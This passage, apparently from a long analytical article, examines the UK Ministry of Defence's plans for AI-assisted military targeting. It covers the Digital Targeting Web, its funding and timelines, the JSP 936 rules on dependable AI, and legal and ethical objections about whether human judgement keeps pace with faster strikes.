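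Knowing that 8% of alerts are correct gives the officer reason to look again, but it does not give certainty about a single strike. Only separate evidence, such as data from another sensor, can show whether this vehicle is a launcher. Checking takes time, so the officer has to give up some "pace" for accuracy.

Forces News framed the interview as a balance between exploiting AI and staying moral. The phrase "morally sound" in its headline was the outlet's own, and the remark about people being killed came near the end. Hockenhull called the ethical use of AI "fundamentally important", but he also argued that using AI well requires understanding it, whereas the headline makes ethics look like a constraint on its use.

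### The ministry's rules

Ten months after the interview, the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In these rules, the ministry largely adopted the second meaning of understanding. It accepted that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be "difficult or impossible", and concluded: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Under the rules, designers, operators and others each need as much understanding as their role requires.

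These rules cover software that recognises objects in surveillance, so they would apply to the launcher model. Its developers would have to define its operating conditions and show that it meets performance targets in them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, gets special attention. Projects with the two highest ratings for ethical risk go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until they have reviewed it.

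The rules are less strict for single decisions. Where AI advises an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information. The ministry uses "should" for good practice and "must" for compulsory steps, so it only recommends the check that would do most to settle whether this vehicle is a launcher.

The ministry also called the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for applying them did not yet exist. In October 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* described the ministry's progress as "formative". The senior officers responsible for AI across defence all said their greatest difficulty was finding enough qualified people. The ministry was still turning general policy into guidance for particular uses. Hockenhull had said in the keynote that defence must win the battle for digital talent, and it needed the same sort of people to understand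 its AI.

*AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), an Alan Turing Institute study, covers more than the ministry's rules, which mainly concern whether a given system is dependable. The researchers drew on literature and on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. They identified technological limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies as key issues for British battlefield command, and expected AI to change command posts, operating concepts and even military identity. If the study is right, an officer could fully understand the launcher model and still not know how it was changing the headquarters.

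### The official position in 2026

By 2026 the language had moved from Hockenhull's "if we get this right" to something closer to an order. Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, his deputy commander at CSOC until that month's handover, told a symposium on 25 March that data now arrived faster than people could think. She concluded that "machine augmentation is non-discretionary" (Marshall, 2026, *Keynote address*). She said that AI would not replace human command but would accelerate intelligence, planning, logistics and targeting "to machine speed". She also called defence's systems and networks "currently fragmented", two and a half years after Hockenhull launched the authority that was meant to connect them.

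Marshall did not repeat Hockenhull's condition about understanding AI. One of her lessons from Ukraine was that forces there retrain targeting algorithms within days and often within hours, which makes the condition harder to meet. Retraining can change a model's error rates, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. She did not say who would test each update.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, went further in June. He announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (Knighton, 2026), to work on intelligence, the electromagnetic picture, operational planning and drone swarms. He said that AI was already cutting CSOC's identification and response times from weeks to hours. Hockenhull had given no such figure for pace. Knighton gave no matching figure for accuracy, and conceded that British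 uses of AI were still small and partly experimental.

Hockenhull had talked about moving people up the value chain. Knighton wanted to turn military headquarters from "people enabled by technology" into "technology enabled by people", starting with AI agents in the Permanent Joint Headquarters. He also argued that defence should take more risk where the opportunity was greater.

He said that humans would remain accountable for any decision to use lethal force, and that such decisions "must be assured". This safeguard is compatible with Hockenhull's argument but does not replace it, because an officer can be fully accountable for a decision that relied on a system they did not understand. RUSI's *Trust in AI* makes a related objection, that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate way to build confidence in military AI.

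Thomas (2026) reported in November, in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, that the ministry already leaves staff to verify AI-generated information themselves in ordinary office work.

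## The Digital Targeting Web

In a May 2026 briefing, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gave a hypothetical example of the Digital Targeting Web connecting one service's sensor to another's weapon. A Royal Navy ship detects several enemy drones flying towards a British base on an island. It destroys some, but others get past. The ship's data goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their own air defences.

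In official language, the ship is a "sensor", the people at the headquarters are "deciders" and the jet is an "effector". The sensor could also be a satellite, and the effector could be a drone or a cyber unit.

In the 2026 interview, The Record compared the web to the Dowding System, which gathered reports of incoming German aircraft in 1940 and directed RAF fighters to meet them. Hockenhull agreed that the underlying logic was not new, but said the scale, speed and complexity had changed because forces now collect far more information and face far more missiles and drones at once.

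AI has its main role between detection and decision. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which tells companies what problems the ministry wants solved, asks for software that automatically identifies targets from all available sources. Machine learning would rank the targets by risk and mission aims, and the system would help match each to a weapon. In the island example, software might work out that two radars are tracking the same drone, that this drone will arrive first, and that a particular jet can reach it in time.

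In his 2025 DSEI keynote, Hockenhull said the web's software would use machine learning and AI to combine intelligence and targeting data. He did not say whether a person would have to approve each strike, or who that person would be. This omission matters because he also wanted defence to make decisions "much, much faster", and human approval takes time. He mentioned ethics once, when he listed academics "exploring AI ethics and quantum encryption" among the people whose help he wanted.

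### An "ecosystem" without a main contract

Hockenhull told the arms companies that the web was "an ecosystem, an orchestration of infrastructure, products, and services", not a single platform, product or software suite. Pollard (2025) had used the word "ecosystem" three months earlier in a parliamentary answer, *Military Intelligence*. Hockenhull said there would be no stand-alone contract to build the web. Defence would instead make a series of smaller investments straight away, with "significant further investment in 2027".

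He named four service programmes as components, alongside projects from his own command:

- **ASGARD**, an Army system for finding and attacking targets at much greater distances.
- **RAPSTONE**, an Army programme to get more lethal equipment to soldiers quickly.
- **Strike Net**, the Navy's component, which he did not describe. In later official accounts the Navy's contribution is the Maritime Fighting Web, a network for its crewed and uncrewed vessels.
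- **NEXUS**, an RAF command system that runs in the cloud, uses AI and passes information directly between aircraft and ground units.

ASGARD predates the Digital Targeting Web. According to *DE&S helps deliver lethal digital-targeting web system*, an article by the defence industry trade association ADS, the defence secretary announced the project in October 2024. Contracts followed in January 2025, and soldiers were trying a prototype in Estonia four months later. ADS reported that decisions that once took hours now took minutes. The Ministry of Defence called the trial a success and said the next phase would be the Army's contribution to the web.

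Hockenhull was therefore truthful in saying that the web was "already in flight", but partly because he was counting work that had begun without it. He also asked companies to treat their existing partnerships with defence as part of the web's "brand". This makes progress hard to judge, since the ministry can enlarge the web by relabelling a programme. A better test is whether ASGARD can send a target to a ship or a jet. Janes (2026) reported that the Army used the web as part of ASGARD that May in Exercise Arrcade Strike, which involved hundreds of soldiers. In November, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* still recommended exercises "at realistic scale" to check that data could cross between the services.

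Hockenhull had more power over the Digital Targeting Web than over earlier attempts at integration. The Integration Design Authority of 2023 could advise projects but not stop them. Under Defence Reform, the government's reorganisation of the ministry, CSOC became the lead command for targeting. He said this gave CSOC authority to "design and implement coherence" across defence, which it would exercise through its Integrated Warfare Centre. But CSOC shares the lead with the ministry's procurement arm, the National Armaments Director Group. In November 2026, RUSI recommended giving the web's leaders more authority and resources. It also asked them to publish the web's technical standards, three years after Hockenhull had launched a team to set standards for all of defence.

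The keynote also introduced the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, which would combine regulars, reservists, civil servants and companies. Companies would take over the tasks that suited them better so that military staff could concentrate on operations. Hockenhull said Britain had to learn from allies that had already reorganised their cyber forces. He called the cyber and electromagnetic domain the "key limiting factor" on an integrated force. This fairly describes the web's main weakness, because an enemy can stop it from working by jamming the links between sensors and weapons.

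The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, said only that work on establishing the force's Digital Warfighting Group, due in July, was "already underway".

### "You can't 10x lethality without it"

Hockenhull linked a tenfold increase in lethality to harnessing data, and then argued that harnessing data required the Digital Targeting Web. He did not define lethality or give a baseline or date for the increase.

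The figure probably comes from the Army, which according to ADS is committed to a tenfold increase in lethality over a decade. Forces News' *New tech will help cut through the clutter* gave the nearer goals of doubling lethality by 2027 and tripling it by 2030. If all three goals use the same starting point and the decade ends in 2035, lethality has to grow by about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030 and then by about 27% a year until 2035, so most of the improvement would come after 2030.

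The size of the increase depends on what is measured. A brigade might be able to find 20 targets a day and have enough missiles to strike 30. If the web let it find 200, it would find ten times as many targets, but its strikes would rise by only half, from 20 to 30. To strike all 200, it would also need more missiles, and enough people to decide on 200 attacks. Hockenhull was probably right that a large increase in lethality needs better data, since a force cannot hit what it has not found, but he did not show that better data would be enough. The ministry seems to accept that it would not be, as it plans to spend £11.1 billion on weapons and munitions in the four years to 2029/30.

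A high strike rate also does not win a war by itself. Ukraine's digital ministry said its targeting system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, a year in which neither side broke through. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, cited reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that February. According to UK Defence Journal, the paper concluded that nobody could yet call the result a strategic victory. It warned against organising targeting around a set number of targets in a set time.

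Hockenhull said in 2026 that nobody can buy a Digital Targeting Web "because they don't exist". Systems with similar purposes do exist, including DELTA, but no company sells one that already connects Britain's ships, aircraft and headquarters, which was presumably his point.

### The dates

Hockenhull said the web would "transform the UK's warfighting capability by 2030". The Strategic Defence Review had recommended a "digital targeting web in 2027", in the words RUSI quotes from it, and the government had accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations. Officials have given four different dates, each for a different stage:

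| Date | Promised result |
|---|---|
| 2026 | A "minimum viable product", the first usable elements |
| 2027 | A digital targeting web, which ministers also call a "wider" web across the armed forces |
| 2030 | Hockenhull's transformation of warfighting capability |
| 2030–35 | Full operating capability |

These dates do not contradict each other if the 2027 web is an early working version and the forces need three more years to change how they fight. But nobody has defined what must be working in 2027. In a January 2026 answer, *Military Intelligence*, Pollard (2026) said the first elements would digitise "selected targeting processes", but he declined to give a date for full implementation. Later that month he said plans for 2027 were progressing. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* pointed out that the web has no end state because it is neither a project nor a programme,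 so it was unclear what would meet the 2027 commitment.

The investment plan makes Hockenhull's own date harder to defend. The ministry now expects the web to reach full operating capability between 2030 and 2035, so any transformation by 2030 would have to come from an unfinished web. His promise of significant investment in 2027 is also hard to reconcile with delivery that year, because earlier spending will have to fund most of what works by then.

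Even so, RUSI judged in November 2026 that the web had advanced "significantly", in technical integration as well as in concept. It found strong foundations, but also remaining gaps in how the ministry was carrying out its ambitions.

### The money

The government announced the web in May 2025, a few days before the review came out. In *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, the Ministry of Defence promised to invest "more than £1 billion" in the web and said it was applying lessons from Ukraine. UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command* repeated the official example of a naval radar or satellite identifying a threat and an F-35 jet or drone dealing with it.

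Computing's *UK commits over £1bn to cyber and digital defence* described the money as spending on cyber and digital capabilities in general, although the ministry had tied it to the targeting web. Army Technology quoted Healey promising the forces "the ability to act at speeds never seen before", and correctly gave 2027 as the review's delivery date. RUSI criticised the review for explaining little about how the ministry would build the web, which it said left companies, the public and the ministry itself unsure what the web would consist of.

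The investment plan of June 2026 raised the amount, allocating £1.8 billion to the web over the four financial years to 2029/30 and £5.5 billion to the Digital Backbone, the networks and cloud services underneath it. Janes called the £1.8 billion "additional", but the ministry's table lists it as spending without separating new money from the £1 billion announced in 2025, so adding the two could count some of it twice.

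The ministry itemised £740 million, about two-fifths of the web's funding. This covers targeting, the analysis of images and maps, protection for satellite navigation and timing, and a defence-wide cloud for secret data. The ministry called this cloud the web's foundation and said a first version would be available later in 2026.

The ministry plans to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the backbone between 2030 and 2035, or about £3.4 billion a year, compared with about £1.8 billion a year before then. About 70% of the total spending would therefore come after the date by which Hockenhull expected a transformation.

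The backbone, which is supposed to bring together 11 sets of digital services, is a particular risk. POST reported that its delivery plans were behind schedule and that delays could hold up the web. Hockenhull, who said he and his team had argued for spending on targeting, welcomed the new funding in his 2026 interview but feared that if defence got the web wrong, "quite a lot" of its other investment would be wasted. He called drones and other uncrewed systems "largely data engines", which are of little use without the right data architecture. The ministry plans to spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, so his warning applies to far more money than the web's own budget.

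### The legal objection

Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* sets out the main legal and moral case against fast AI targeting. It cites legal scholars who argue that putting speed first "leaves little room for human judgement", and a US think tank's estimate that small army teams could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. It also argues that, unlike a tool such as a tank, AI becomes part of how people think about a decision, which makes it harder for them to control, and that AI can weaken their moral restraint.

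The legal part of the objection rests on two rules of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to check a target and to limit harm to civilians. Both require judgement about particular circumstances, such as whether people near a vehicle are soldiers or refugees. If ten people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision. However, many tactical decisions are not attacks, and moving a surveillance drone, for example, does not require legal advice.

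The web can speed up strikes without reducing the time for judgement if it saves time only on handling data. Suppose a strike takes an hour, with 50 minutes spent finding and passing on data and 10 minutes deciding whether to attack. If the web cuts the data work to 5 minutes, the strike takes 15 minutes and staff still have 10 to decide. But the web will also find more targets, and if the same staff have to judge five times as many, they will have 2 minutes for each. The objection that the web squeezes out judgement is therefore strong only if targets increase greatly without more people to assess them, and "10x lethality" suggests a large increase in targets.

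The best official reply is in the 2026 Challenge Book, where the Ministry of Defence said that humans must "remain in the loop", that AI should support their decisions rather than make them, and that it must work within the existing legal framework for targeting. In the ministry's example, operators check the AI's outputs against the rules of engagement. The ministry also asked for auditable records of decisions, so that investigators could later find out who had approved what. Its earlier policy, *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), says that defence will not adopt AI "for its own sake".

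This answers the question the keynote left open, but only part of the objection. The ministry set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of targets per operator, so someone who approved a strike every few seconds without looking closely would still count as being in the loop. Computer Weekly reported a similar criticism from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group's director also said that faster targeting would "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. That goes too far, since better data can also show that a target is civilian.

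The web's core team weakened the official reply by stating as one of its principles that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI's researchers said in August 2026 that this misunderstood what safeguards are for. Extra checks take extra time, even when software does them. The principle could be read more charitably to mean that lawyers can do much of their work in advance, for example by marking hospitals and schools on a shared map, so that the final check is quicker than it is today. But a quick check must still be able to stop an attack, and a rule that it may never slow one down would defeat its purpose.

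Some of the practitioners RUSI interviewed doubted that Britain could hold itself to rigorous safeguards when its enemies did not feel bound by them. This may be a real military disadvantage, but British forces have to obey the law whether or not their enemies do.

Human approval also does not prevent every mistake. RUSI's researchers noted that reports blamed human error for a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed over 150 people, mainly children. They expected that in a large war mid-level or junior commanders would have to authorise most strikes, and that ministers would bear the political consequences. If they are right, much will depend on how well those commanders are trained and what limits their superiors set beforehand.

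### Allied data and the second check

In 2026 Hockenhull wanted the web to reach beyond British forces. He said the real ambition was "anybody's sensor to anybody's shooter", rather than "any sensor to any shooter", as people describe it. For example, a Royal Navy system might detect a threat that a Netherlands Air Force aircraft then strikes. The Challenge Book likewise includes a requirement to pass British targeting data directly to an ally's weapon.

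He acknowledged the difficulty of relying on another country's information, and trusting that the process behind it was sound, when taking action that could kill someone. "If the missile's inbound, there may be no time for a second check," he said. Britain already accepted this with some close partners and would have to accept it "on a much larger scale".

In missile defence, this is compatible with his argument of early 2024 that anyone making a lethal decision with AI must understand how the AI works, though the two positions seem to conflict. Automatic air defences react faster than people can. POST said in an earlier briefing on automation that such systems, including Britain's Phalanx gun system, had been in use for over 20 years. Operators test the system in advance and decide when and where to switch it on, so they can meet Hockenhull's demand for understanding before a missile appears.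 The system can still make mistakes, such as taking a friendly aircraft for a missile.

The need to act quickly against an incoming missile does not justify skipping the second check before a deliberate attack on a building or a headquarters. That target will usually still be there in ten minutes, and civilians may be inside. Hockenhull did not distinguish between the two cases. The Dutch aircraft in his example "strikes" a threat, which could mean shooting down a missile or bombing the people who launched it.

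The hardest case lies between the two. Suppose a British ship reports a mobile launcher that may fire within minutes, and a Dutch pilot can destroy it. People could die if the pilot waits, but the target might be a lorry beside a village. The pilot cannot examine the British software and may not know how often it makes mistakes in that kind of terrain. RUSI warned of a related danger, that an unconnected allied system could mark a place as a legitimate target when another ally had ruled it out because of the risk to civilians.

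Hockenhull's two positions are compatible here only if allies first share test results and error rates, agree which targets need a second check, and arrange to send the pilot a measure of confidence along with the location. He said the web had to be built closely with NATO and that it raised "hard questions of trust and law", but he did not propose such an arrangement. RUSI wanted allies to align their targeting policies and procedures "now rather than later".
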